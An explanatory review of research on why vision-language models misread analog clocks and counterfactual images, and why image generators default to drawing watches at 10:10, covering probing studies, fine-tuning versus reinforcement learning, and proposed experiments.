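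*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the most striking result, from the text version of V-IRL. The researchers trained the model with absolute directions, such as north, and tested it with relative ones, such as left. Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct steps on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered it from 80.8% to 1.3%. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits*, reinforcement learning also generalised in the picture versions and improved the model's visual recognition. That matters for clocks, where much of the difficulty is in seeing the hands. The model still needed some supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning so that it would follow the required format.

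The model that scored 1.3% may have kept giving directions in the old vocabulary rather than forgotten how to navigate, since guessing among a handful of moves would probably have scored higher. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) supports an explanation of this kind with experiments on GeneralPoints and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Models trained on a single wording of the instructions kept to the old meaning after the instructions changed. When the researchers varied the instructions in training, supervised fine-tuning generalised well to new ones.

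Chu and colleagues had tried another kind of variety, training on less polished examples that included errors and messages from the checker, but the model still did worse on the changed task. Together, the two results suggest that variety helps when the training examples vary in the feature that will later change. This makes it less likely that a model would learn the general rule from just any sufficiently varied collection of clocks.

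More encouragingly, Lin and colleagues also found that models did much better on problems harder than any in training when the training answers included worked steps. These problems included larger Sokoban grids with more boxes and sums with five cards instead of four. The worked steps laid out a procedure, and at least part of it carried over to the harder problems.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) similarly criticises the original claim because Chu and colleagues trained without long worked reasoning and some later studies trained only briefly. It adds that many comparisons measure whether a model keeps its old abilities rather than whether it acquires new ones that generalise. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) re-examines the claim by looking at the data used for supervised fine-tuning. The simple contrast between the two methods has not held up well,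 but reinforcement learning may still do better when both have good data.

These criticisms apply to the clock studies too. Choi and colleagues used three wordings of the prompt for training and a fourth for testing, which guards against the problem of fixed instructions. But they trained on bare answers such as "08:05", as did the developer of *Time Wizard*, and the clocks that migonsa published for Fu and colleagues' experiments also come with only the time. None of the training answers included the steps for reading a clock, such as finding the minute hand at 210° and the hour hand at 77.5° and working out from these angles that the time is 2:35. The models had to discover the procedure from the answers alone, so their failures don't show that supervised fine-tuning can't teach it.

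### Learning the rule or covering more cases

The gains have two plausible explanations. Varied pictures may push a network towards the general rule, because the rule is the only thing all the clocks share. Or each kind of picture may improve performance only on clocks of that kind, and the total score rises because the training covers more of the test.

One way to compare them is to measure how much of the improvement on familiar clocks carries over to a kind left out of training. If accuracy goes from $B$ to $A$, this share is

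$$T = \frac{A_{\text{left out}} - B_{\text{left out}}}{A_{\text{included}} - B_{\text{included}}}.$$

A value of 1 means that the whole gain carried over, and 0 means that none did. Yang and colleagues' network could not read clocks before training, so $B$ is close to zero. If photographs count as the kind left out, $T$ was about an eighth after training on plain drawings and nearly two-thirds once the drawings included tilt, blur and shadows. This rise is consistent with the general rule, but the second explanation also predicts it, because the researchers chose those additions to imitate photographs, and the largest gain came from tilted views, which are common in photographs.

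A better experiment would use a program that varies about ten features of a clock independently, including the thickness, length, tips and colours of the hands, the numerals, and the direction in which the dial runs. Researchers would train copies of one model on one, three, six or nine kinds of variation, using the same number of pictures each time, and test each copy on a kind it had not seen. They would repeat this with each kind left out in turn. $T$ should rise towards 1 as the number of kinds grows if variety teaches the model the general rule. If more variety only adds to the cases the model has covered, $T$ should stay near 0, except where the missing kind resembles one that was included.

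Güzelant and colleagues held back eight of 20 styles when they trained their image generator. But each style is a phrase in the prompt, such as "a brass analog clock", which is more likely to change the clock's case than the way its hands work. The experiment needs changes that would make particular shortcuts fail.

A rising $T$ could still mean that the model had become good at finding any kind of hand without learning how the hour and minute hands are linked. Clocks with a thick minute hand and a thin hour hand, and clocks showing impossible times, would help to separate these abilities. A backwards dial needs its own score because reversing the direction of the angles is harder than ignoring a new colour. Given what happened with *Time Wizard*, the researchers would also have to tune the learning rate for every copy. They could repeat the series with worked answers and with reinforcement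 learning.

A small version would be easy to run. Migonsa's collection labels its clocks by style, so a researcher could train one copy of a model on normal clocks and another on both normal and distorted ones, then test both on clocks with altered hands. The final training run for *Time Wizard* took 142 seconds and cost about fifteen cents. With only three types of clock, the experiment couldn't show whether transfer keeps growing with variety, but it would show whether training on distorted dials helps a model read altered hands it has never seen.

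## Is the information missing from the model, or present and not used?

More training can correct a wrong reading only if it changes the part of the model that caused it. The language model receives the picture only as numbers from the vision encoder. If clocks showing 7:45 and 8:45 produce the same numbers, the language model cannot tell them apart by reasoning. If the numbers differ, the language model received information that distinguishes the two times, and the mistake happened after the encoder.

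### Three possible faults

The encoder may lose a detail, such as a small difference in the angle of a clock hand. The language model may receive the detail but not use it. Or a remembered fact may override the detail, so the model reports what such pictures usually show.

Researchers look for lost details with a probe, a simple classifier that they train on a model's internal numbers while leaving the model itself unchanged. The most common kind is a linear probe. For a yes-or-no question it computes

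$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b),$$

where $x$ is the list of numbers for a picture, $p$ is the probability of "yes", and $\sigma$ again keeps the result between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$. If the probe gives correct answers about new pictures, the numbers carry the information in a form that is easy to read out.

Each fault should produce a different set of results.

| Fault | Probe on the encoder's output | Model's answers on unfamiliar subjects | Typical wrong answer |
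|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder loses the detail | Wrong | Wrong | A guess or a common answer |
| The language model doesn't use it | Right | Wrong | A guess or a common answer |
| A remembered fact overrides it | Right | Right | The usual fact about the subject |

A model that wrongly answers 10:10 may be overriding visual information with a memorized answer, or it may be unable to make out the hands. To show that memory caused the error, researchers also have to show that the detail reached the language model, and that the model can report the same kind of detail when the image doesn't suggest a familiar answer.

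### Does the encoder sort clocks by time or by appearance?

Hu and colleagues used their matched pictures of dials to examine the visual features of Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model. In one test, they checked how often the picture with the most similar features showed exactly the same reading under different conditions. It did so 77.33% of the time. They also computed a silhouette score, which measures how tightly pictures of the same reading cluster together. For each picture it is

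$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where $a$ is the average distance to other pictures with the same reading and $b$ is the average distance to pictures with the nearest other reading. A score of 1 means perfectly separate clusters and 0 means that they overlap. The model's average was 0.0725.

The paper concludes from this that current models "encode appearance more strongly than physical state". The 77.33% doesn't support that, because it means the closest picture usually had the same reading. If appearance mattered more, the closest picture should usually have had the same lighting and viewpoint but a different reading. The paper doesn't give the number of pictures or readings in the comparison, so the chance level is unknown. If there were only four readings, guessing would succeed about a quarter of the time. The paper also doesn't report how often the closest picture had the same appearance,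 which is needed to support the claim.

The silhouette score is better evidence that the clusters overlap, but features that changed smoothly with the time would place neighbouring readings such as 12:00 and 12:01 close together, which lowers the score even though Hu and colleagues want features ordered in this way. Both measures also give every feature equal weight. A model could represent the time accurately in a few features and the lighting in hundreds of others, and its pictures would still cluster poorly by time, although a trained probe would find the few useful features.

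A direct comparison would test whether the model's features follow the time shown or the picture's appearance. For each picture of a clock, the researchers could take a second picture with the same time but different lighting and a third with the same lighting but a different time, then count how often each is closer to the first in its features. They could then widen the gap between the times from one minute to six hours. If features follow appearance, the picture with the same lighting should be closer even when the times are hours apart.

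The model's answers were much worse than its retrieval score. On clocks with little change in lighting or angle, it gave the exact time for 5.1% and came within one minute for 16.8%. If the retrieval test included many different times, the encoder's features contained much more information about the time than the answers did, and the language model also contributed to the errors.

### Training the features, the steps and the reward

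Hu and colleagues' remedy, which they call TriSCA, has three stages. In the first, they freeze the language model and train only the visual part on 400,000 sets of three synthetic pictures. Each set has an anchor $a$, a picture $p$ with the same reading but a different appearance, and a picture $n$ with a different reading. If $f$ gives a picture's features, the added penalty for one set is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; \lVert f(a)-f(p)\rVert - \lVert f(a)-f(n)\rVert + m\bigr).$$

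The penalty is zero when $n$ is farther from the anchor than $p$ is by at least the margin $m$. The margin grows with the difference between the readings, so 12:00 has to end up farther from 6:00 than from 12:01. During this stage the model also trains on the correct answers in the usual way.

The second stage trains the model on worked answers, which the clock training by Choi and colleagues lacked. From 200,000 synthetic pictures, the model learns to find the pointer, estimate its position, match that position to the scale and then give the reading. The third stage is reinforcement learning on 1,273 photographs of real dials. Its main reward is $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is the size of the error and $\sigma$ sets the tolerance, so an answer one minute off gets a higher reward than an answer an hour off, a distinction that ordinary training on tokens doesn't make.

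After training, same-reading retrieval rose to 90.00% and the silhouette score to 0.3409. The share of the least altered clocks read exactly rose from 5.1% to 37.4%, and the share read to within a minute rose from 16.8% to 67.2%. Accuracy also rose from 12.0% to 28.5% on the photographs of dials in MeasureBench, the separate set of instruments, so the gain wasn't confined to the researchers' own pictures.

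Changes in appearance still reduced accuracy considerably. When the researchers altered the angle and lighting together, the trained model's exact accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.0%. Molmo2-8B, an open model without this training, kept a larger share of its exact accuracy, falling from 20.1% to 16.1%. But the trained model looked more stable when readings within one minute counted as correct, keeping about two-thirds of its accuracy while Molmo2-8B kept less than half.

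Hu and colleagues also tried each combination of stages on the pictures with altered angle and lighting. The table gives the percentage of exact readings.

| Stages | Clocks | Gauges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Features only | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Worked answers only | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Reward only | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Features and worked answers | 11.0 | 12.1 |
| Features and reward | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Worked answers and reward | 5.6 | 3.0 |
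| All three | 20.0 | 18.4 |

The researchers take the first stage's lead as confirmation that the features are the main problem, but that stage had a learning rate 100 times that of the other two and twice as many training items as the second. It was also trained on answers, so some of its gain may come from ordinary fine-tuning rather than from the distances between pictures. Rerunning the first stage without the distance penalty would separate the two effects.

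In the first stage, the encoder changed while the language model stayed fixed, and the answers improved, so the encoder's original output was part of the problem. That output may still have contained the time, but in a form that this language model couldn't use.

### Details that reach the model but not the answer

Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) had found this kind of gap on simpler pictures. In *Vision language models are blind*, they gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two Claude models seven tasks that they expected people to do perfectly. The models had to decide whether two circles overlapped, count the crossings of two lines, name a circled letter in a word, count overlapping shapes, count nested squares, count the rows and columns of a grid, and follow coloured paths on a small subway map. The models averaged 58.07%, compared with 24% for guessing, and the best, Claude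 3.5 Sonnet, scored 77.84%. The researchers later added two models that reason at length, and the better one scored 71.59%, so more reasoning didn't remove the difficulty.

The encoders of two small open models kept the details needed for the circle-overlap and line-crossing tasks. Linear probes trained on those encoders reached at least 99.47% on these tasks. On its own, the effect of spacing would suggest that encoders lose such details. Many models improved when the shapes were farther apart, and Claude 3 Sonnet gained 63 percentage points at counting circles on simplified pictures.

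We can't draw conclusions about GPT-4o or Claude from these probes, because outsiders can't examine those models' encoders. A probe also faces an easier problem than the model, because it is trained on labelled examples of one task and can give only a few answers, while the model has to work out what the question means. The commercial models' scores are now out of date, but the finding about encoders has held up better. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that probes could still recover exact counts at the input to the language model in Qwen3.5-27B, a much newer system.

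*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared encoders with whole models on six tasks. In three of them, one photograph has a marked point, a second has four points labelled A to D, and the task is to find the match. To test the encoder alone, the researchers compared its features at the marked points and chose the most similar pair. To test the whole model, they asked it the question in words, then repeated the question with a blank picture. The results below, in percentages, are for models built on DINOv2, an encoder that learned from pictures without captions.

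| Task | Encoder alone | Whole model | Whole model, blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same spot in two views | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Match the same part of two objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Match parts with the same use | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Say which object is closer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Match art styles | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Find the different object | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

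On several tasks, the picture hardly helped the whole model, and on two the model did better with a blank picture. The model also chose each answer letter about as often with a picture as without one, so biases from the language model seem to have determined many answers.

But the encoder test was easier. The researchers supplied the exact positions of the marked points and the right operation for comparing them, while the whole model had to find the points, read their labels and work out how to compare them. The developers of these models had also trained only the small network that connects the encoder to the language model. The language model had never trained on pictures, so its failure to use them is less surprising. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues partly addressed this second problem by finding similar drops in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the encoder for use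 with the rest of the model.

They then tested three explanations. Readouts from later parts of the model still worked, so the information generally survived until the last layer, where much of it was sometimes lost. They tried to improve the prompt by training up to ten extra vectors in front of it, but this helped only a little. They also fine-tuned the encoder, the connecting network or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting 16.7 million parameters each time. Fine-tuning the language model brought the largest gain on most tasks, and afterwards it attended more to the marked points.

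That last result is better evidence than any of the readouts. The encoder was unchanged, so the language model could improve at using the picture only if the encoder had already supplied the information. But the language model may not have learned to compare two points in different pictures until fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that it could already use that information.

### Five-legged animals

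A remembered fact can lead a model to a wrong answer only when the picture contradicts it, so Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, made counterfactual images, which show familiar things with one fact altered. They gave dogs a fifth leg, birds a third leg and the Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and changed flags, chessboards, other game boards and optical illusions. They also drew grids of shapes in which one cell broke the pattern. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

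Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered set they averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers fit the familiar version of the picture instead. They counted the legs correctly on only 2.12% of animals. The 17.05% average is slightly too high because it includes unaltered illusions as well as altered ones. Without any illusions, on which guessing would score 50%, the average is 11.4%.

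The perfect score on ordinary pictures shows that the models knew facts such as how many legs a dog has. They could have answered from memory without looking at the legs, so the score doesn't show that they could count, and the fall from 100% to 17% doesn't measure how much memory harmed their counting.

Changing the pictures gives better evidence that memory influences the answers. When the researchers wrote the subject's name above the picture, accuracy fell by 4.49 points, although the part the models had to count stayed the same. When they removed the background, accuracy rose by 21.09 points and familiar answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. For animals, removing the background meant cropping out much of the body, which may also have made the legs easier to find, but a change in visibility can't explain the effect of the written name.

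Asking the models to look again did little. Telling them to answer only from what was visible raised accuracy by 1.87 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.70. Examples helped GPT-4.1 more. After seeing a normal animal and a five-legged one, it counted the legs correctly on 25.27% of the altered animals, up from 9.52%. With more strongly worded labels and a hint that the test animal had an unusual number of legs, it reached 60.81%. This gain may not reflect better counting, because 68 of the 91 animals were mammals with five legs, and a model that responded to the hint by always answering "five" would have scored about 75%.

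With the same help, o4-mini's familiar answers fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%. On almost four-fifths of the questions, it gave an answer that was neither the familiar number nor the right one. Its reliance on memory had hidden a second problem, its inability to count the legs.

Newer models gave mixed results. Grok 4 scored 17.71%, about the same as the first five models, even though it gave fewer familiar answers. GPT-5 scored 30.72%, mostly because it got 84.72% of the chess pieces right; it got only 4.76% of the animals right. GPT-5's average is somewhat uncertain. The paper reports a score of 18.15% on both game boards and patterned grids, but no whole number of correct answers to the 168 board questions gives 18.15%, so the board figure is probably a copying error.

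Larger models weren't less likely to give the familiar answer either. Qwen2.5-VL's 72-billion-parameter version gave it 67.94% of the time, against 52.56% for the 7-billion-parameter version. Moondream-2B, a much smaller model that its developers had trained to count, counted the legs correctly for 74.36% of the animals. So a vision-language model could count these legs in 2025, but general skill at visual questions wasn't enough.

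These models are now old, but the problem persisted for at least a few months after them. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) altered classic optical illusions so that the right answer changed, and many models still gave the original answer.

### How much of the leg error is memory?

Vo, Dang and colleagues studied LLaVA-OneVision-S, an open model whose small language model has half a billion parameters. They trained probes at three points in the model to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones. For comparison, they did the same with drawings of four or five rectangles, because rectangles have no usual number.

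| | Animals | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's output | 95.26% | 99.42% |
| Probe after the connecting network | 91.24% | 98.41% |
| Probe on the last layer of the language model | 89.08% | 100.00% |
| The model's own answers | 49.71% | 65.52% |

The model answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. Vo, Dang and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg but the language model overrides that information with memorised knowledge.

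The rectangles suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The model has no remembered fact about them that could conflict with the picture, and the probe on the last layer was perfect, yet the model's own answers were only 15.5 points better than guessing. It had trouble turning the information into an answer even without a conflicting memory. Memory may account for the difference between the animals and the rectangles, but animals are also harder to see, as the lower probe scores show.

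The animal probes may also have detected something other than the extra leg. An image generator made the five-legged animals by adding a leg to existing pictures. If the four-legged pictures didn't go through the same editing, it could have left small traces that a probe would pick up. A program drew the rectangles, so they avoid this problem and are more reliable evidence.

### Sorting errors one at a time

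An average can't show which fault caused a particular wrong answer. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) developed a series of tests to identify the fault, using questions such as where the actor in a photograph was born. They first removed questions that any of their four open models could answer when shown a blank white picture.

For each remaining question, they checked whether the model recognised the subject. It had to answer yes to the right name and no to three wrong ones, which random guessing would achieve one time in sixteen. If the model passed but got the original question wrong, they asked again with the subject's name in the question. If it now answered correctly, the model contained the fact but hadn't been able to retrieve it from the picture. If it was still wrong, the fact was probably missing from the model.

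Missing facts were usually the largest group, at 37% to 38% of the questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings and 51% to 64% of those about plants and animals. Facts that the models could recall only when given the name made up 13% to 21%. Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, similarly found that models' ability to recall facts about something fell by half when they had to rely on a picture of it rather than its name.

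Poor-quality pictures were rare in these collections, so Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues made their own by blurring, compressing and shrinking pictures until the model stopped recognising the subject. They then trained probes to predict each test's result before the model began to answer. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and a probe scores higher when it finds more of the cases in question with fewer false alarms.

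| What the probe predicts | Best average score | Random score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model recognises the subject | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Whether a recognition failure comes from a degraded picture | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Whether a model that recognises the subject will answer correctly | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Whether naming the subject would fix a wrong answer | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The 97.0 is less impressive than it looks because only one group of pictures had been artificially damaged, so a probe could succeed by detecting blur. The last score, which measures the distinction that matters most here, is the lowest and barely above chance. The probes could hardly separate a fact the model lacked from one it had but couldn't access.

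Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 points when the researchers used the predictions to choose a remedy. Depending on the predicted fault, GPT-5 repaired the picture, identified the subject, rewrote the question or supplied facts. Supplying facts produced the largest share of the gain in most cases, and any model should do better when a stronger one gives it relevant facts. Giving the same kinds of help at random would show how much the predictions added. The researchers warn that their labels describe how a model behaves on the tests and don't prove what caused an error.

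The method would suit clocks well because the missing fact would be a rule that a researcher can state. The model would first have to confirm that the hour hand is between the seven and the eight, and reject three other positions. It would then read the clock. If it got the time wrong, the researcher would describe the positions of both hands in words and ask again. A correct answer would mean that the model knew the rule but couldn't apply it to the picture. On ClockBench, models usually did the arithmetic correctly after reading the clock correctly, which makes this result plausible, but adding minutes to a time is a different task from working out the time from two hands.

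### From decoding to use

A successful probe shows that the information is recoverable, but the model may never use it. An encoder's numbers contain far more than any one answer needs, including the lighting, the colour of the wall and the style of the frame. In the clearest example, a probe on the last layer of LLaVA-OneVision-S could tell four rectangles from five perfectly, but the model's answer, one step later, was often wrong.

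Failed probes are ambiguous too, because a probe can miss information that is present. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* found that simple probes recovered quantities well but did poorly on questions about individual parts and how they relate. The probes used features averaged over all the patches of each picture and were trained on only 100 objects. Averaging removes much of the information about where things are, so a probe that used the patches separately might have done better. For the same reason, a failed probe on averaged features wouldn't prove that an encoder had lost the angle of a clock hand.

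Probe scores can also rise partway through a model. According to *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025), readouts for separating objects from their surroundings improve through the first two-thirds of the language model, then get much worse. Because the language model can't restore details that the encoder lost, its earlier layers probably rearrange the details they receive into a form that is easier to read, before the later layers shift to producing words.

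Changing a model and seeing how its answers change gives stronger evidence. Researchers can fine-tune one part at a time or alter what the model attends to as it works. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) found that models often attended to the right part of a picture while giving a wrong answer. Using that attention to highlight the relevant region raised accuracy across several model families without any training, so the models had located useful evidence but hadn't made full use of it.

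Interventions can also show that one part of a model compensates for another. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues switched off some of the attention in three models so that tokens couldn't exchange information through it. They found that the encoders supplied information about meaning in a readable form, and that a language model could compensate for some weaknesses in what it received. A fault in the encoder therefore needn't produce a wrong answer, and an encoder that works well with one language model may fail with another.

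None of these studies has traced a hand's angle from a clock picture to the model's answer, but the Othello experiment suggests a way to do it. Researchers would train a probe to find the direction in the model's numbers that corresponds to the hour hand's angle, then shift the numbers along that direction by the equivalent of 30°. If the model uses this information, its answer should change by an hour while the minutes stay the same, and a random shift of equal size shouldn't have that effect. They could then repeat the test with a shift of only 15°, so that the hour hand no longer agrees with the minute hand. A model that combines the hands by the rule should become less certain or call the clock impossible, while a model that reads each hand separately should still give an ordinary time.

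## Can image generators draw what they have rarely seen?

Drawing a clock means applying the rule for reading one in reverse, from a time to the angles of two hands. It leaves less room for error, because both hands must be right, whereas a reader could in principle work out the time from the hour hand alone. A generator that has mostly seen watches set to one time must also put the hands in positions it has rarely seen to draw any other time.

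Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to a picture, and a network learns to predict that noise with the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. The training penalty is

$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise that the software added, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction, $z_t$ is the noisy picture, $t$ is the noise level and $c$ is the caption. The penalty adds up errors over the whole picture. Clock hands cover very little of it, so a network can put them in the wrong place and still do well.

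### Why watches show 10:10

Watch advertisements have usually shown 10:10 since the 1950s, according to *Why Is 10 Past 10 the Default Setting for Clocks and Watches* (Karim, Lützenkirchen and colleagues, 2017). In the 1920s and 1930s they almost always showed 8:20. Both settings are symmetrical and leave the maker's logo visible, but 10:10 looks like a smile and 8:20 like a frown.

The researchers showed 46 people pictures of 20 watches, each set to 10:10, 8:20 and 11:30. People found the watches more pleasant at 10:10 than at either other time. They were also less reluctant to buy them at 10:10 than at 11:30, though on average they didn't want to buy any. The frown shape that the hands make at 8:20 didn't measurably lower ratings, which were about the same as at 11:30.

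Image generators presumably learn the convention from photographs of this kind, but Cazzaniga, who measured it in generated pictures, points out that his experiment doesn't identify its source.

### Four ways to ask for a time

In October 2026, Cazzaniga asked 52 image models for pictures of three identical wristwatches, wall clocks or alarm clocks in a row. When the request didn't mention a time, 67% of the images had all three clocks at 10:10. This shows what the models draw by default and isn't an error, since any time would have been acceptable.

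Cazzaniga then asked the 20 current models for clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, in varying order. One version of the request gave the times in digits. Another described the position of the hands. For 2:35, the hour hand was "seven twelfths of the way from the 2 to the 3" and the minute hand was exactly at the 7. The last version added a plain diagram with the hands in the right places. He kept the first image from every request and used AI models to read the clocks.

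| Request to the current models | All three clocks right | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time | – | 69% |
| Times in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Hands described in words | 30% | 18% |
| Description and diagram | 75% | 2% |

Two models couldn't accept a diagram as input. The other 18 succeeded 38% of the time with digits and 33% with words, so the diagram about doubled their success rate. Luck explains almost none of the successes, because hands placed at random would fall within Cazzaniga's tolerances on about one dial in 60, and on all three dials in about one image in 216,000.

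Hardly any individual model performed close to the averages. Eleven of the 20 never got all three clocks right from digits, while eight others produced 59 of the 61 correct images. The results for single dials show the same split. With digits, 43% of the dials were right. If each dial had independently had a 43% chance of being right, only 8% of the images would have been fully correct, but 34% were.

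| Model | Dials at 10:10 when no time was requested | Correct images from digits | From words | With the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Flux.2 Max | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
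| Krea 2 | 21 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Preferring 10:10 and being unable to draw other times are separate problems. Seedream 5 Pro nearly always drew 10:10 when the prompt left the time open, but it correctly drew every time that was requested in digits. Ideogram 4.5 seldom drew 10:10 when the time was left open, yet it never got three clocks right from text. When Cazzaniga repeated the experiment with 12 of the models on a second platform, Ideogram scored 0 out of 18 with digits and 17 out of 18 with the diagram. The overall results were also similar to those of the first experiment, at 54% with digits, 50% with words and 81% with the diagram. Because the repeat used the same models, it shows that the results are repeatable, but not that they apply to other models.

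When a prompt gives the time in digits, the model has to work out where the hands go. A description of the hands gives their positions directly, so it should have helped if the models had lacked only the rule for turning a time into two positions. On the 18 models, the description did slightly worse than digits, by 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 10 points worse to 1 point better. Many of the models therefore have trouble drawing a hand from a description, whether or not they have learned the rule. The wording may have been part of the problem, since few captions mention twelfths of the distance between two numerals.

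The diagram results show that MAI Image 2.5 can draw hands at these angles, which its results from text did not suggest. But a model can copy a diagram without knowing what 2:35 means. The diagram also made some dials flatter and plainer, and so perhaps easier to draw or read.

In six images from an earlier trial, the model printed the requested time as text on the dial but left the hands at 10:10. One of these images shows three watches with 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 in their date windows, and the hands on all three are at 10:10.

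The two GPT 2.5 models got every clock right in both experiments, which is the best evidence here that a generator can turn a written time into hand positions. But Cazzaniga tested only three times, all multiples of five minutes, and couldn't see whether the platforms process a prompt before the generator receives it. If another model first works out the hand positions and rewrites the prompt, the generator itself may not have learned how to convert a time into positions.

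### Giving the generator angles

Güzelant and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older open image generator, the angles of the clock hands directly instead of describing them in words. Before they trained it, this model and three other open models put both hands within 6° of the requested positions on fewer than 1% of clocks, which is close to guessing.

A plain number is an awkward way to represent an angle, because 359° and 1° are almost the same direction but far apart as numbers. Güzelant and colleagues replaced each angle with two numbers,

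$$\phi(\theta) = (\sin\theta, \cos\theta),$$

which give the position of a point on a circle, so that neighbouring directions always have similar values. A small network turned the four numbers for the two hands into two tokens. The software put one in the prompt before "hour hand" and the other before "minute hand", in the places where ordinary words would go.

The model still had to learn which part of the picture each token controlled. In 55% of the training examples, the researchers let a token affect only the area around its own hand. In another 30% it could affect the whole clock, and in the rest its effect was unrestricted. They then trained the model further to prefer the correct assignment of the two tokens over the swapped one, much as Choi and colleagues did for clock reading.

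The researchers compared the full method with versions that had parts missing or replaced. The ranges below cover the results from the three automatic readers used to judge the drawings.

| Version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Both hands within 6° |
|---|---|
| Time written in the prompt, no training | 0.4–0.9% |
| Hand positions described in words, no training | 0.3–0.8% |
| Training with text only | 0.2–0.7% |
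| Tokens made from raw numbers | 0–0.9% |
| Tokens made from angles sorted into bins | 20–55% |
| Sine and cosine, but no limits on where tokens act | 9–10% |
| Full method | 63–78% |

Training with text left the model at chance, so training on more clocks wasn't enough. Güzelant and colleagues attribute the difference to the tokens. The tokens were necessary in this experiment, but without limits on where they acted, the model reached only about 10%, so the encoding alone can't explain the whole difference.

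With raw numbers, accuracy over the whole dial was no better than chance. The jump from 359° to 0° doesn't explain this, because it should mainly affect hands near the twelve, and not a clock at 6:30. That version may have failed to train. Raw numbers worked much better on the researchers' other task, drawing a given fraction of a pizza, pie or other round object. There they came within a tenth of the requested fraction 85.7% of the time, against 89.5% for sine and cosine. But with sine and cosine, a request for a whole pizza sometimes produced a thin slice, because an empty plate and a whole pizza have the same end angle.

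Smaller differences between versions are also uncertain. When the researchers trained the full method three times from different random starting points, one reader's scores averaged 72.4%, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points. Such variation might explain the 5 to 12 points that they attribute to training against swaps, but the gap between 1% and 63% is far too large to come from it.

A formula outside the network converts 2:35 into two angles, and the network learns to draw hands at those angles, so this generator can work without being able to tell the time. It may have learned nothing about how the hands move together. One test would be to request an impossible clock, with the hour hand exactly on three and the minute hand exactly on six, since its training clocks all showed possible times. A network that had learned the link might move the hour hand to where it belongs at 3:30, whereas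 one that treats the hands separately should draw both at the requested angles.

### Combining attributes never shown together

Some researchers train small diffusion models from scratch on simple shapes so that they know exactly which images the models have seen. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) used circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small, eight combinations in all. They trained on four of them: a large red circle and the three shapes that differ from it in one attribute. The labels were short codes for the attributes, so the model didn't have to interpret language.

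The model learned to draw all four missing combinations. It first learned those that differed from a training shape in one attribute, such as a large blue triangle. It learned the small blue triangle, which differs from every training shape in at least two attributes, last and rather suddenly, after about 40 passes through the data.

Okawa and colleagues explain the jump by multiplication. A drawing is right only if every attribute is right. A model that gets shape and size right 95% of the time but colour only half the time succeeds on 45% of drawings, and when colour catches up the figure becomes 86%. More generally, if a model has a chance $p$ of picking up each of $n$ abilities at every step, the chance that it has all of them after $t$ steps is

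$$P = \bigl(1-(1-p)^t\bigr)^n.$$

When a task combines more abilities, the curve stays low for longer and then climbs more steeply. The ability to combine them can therefore seem to appear suddenly, even though the individual abilities improve gradually. The same applies to Cazzaniga's test, where one misplaced hand out of six makes the whole image wrong.

The success depended on which four combinations the researchers chose. In another experiment, the only small shape in training was a blue triangle. When prompted for a small circle, the model drew a small triangle, because "small" and "triangle" had always appeared together in training. This is the same kind of shortcut as sorting stars from moons by position. Fine-tuning didn't fix it. Adding large blue triangles left the error in place, and adding small circles made the model forget combinations it could draw before.

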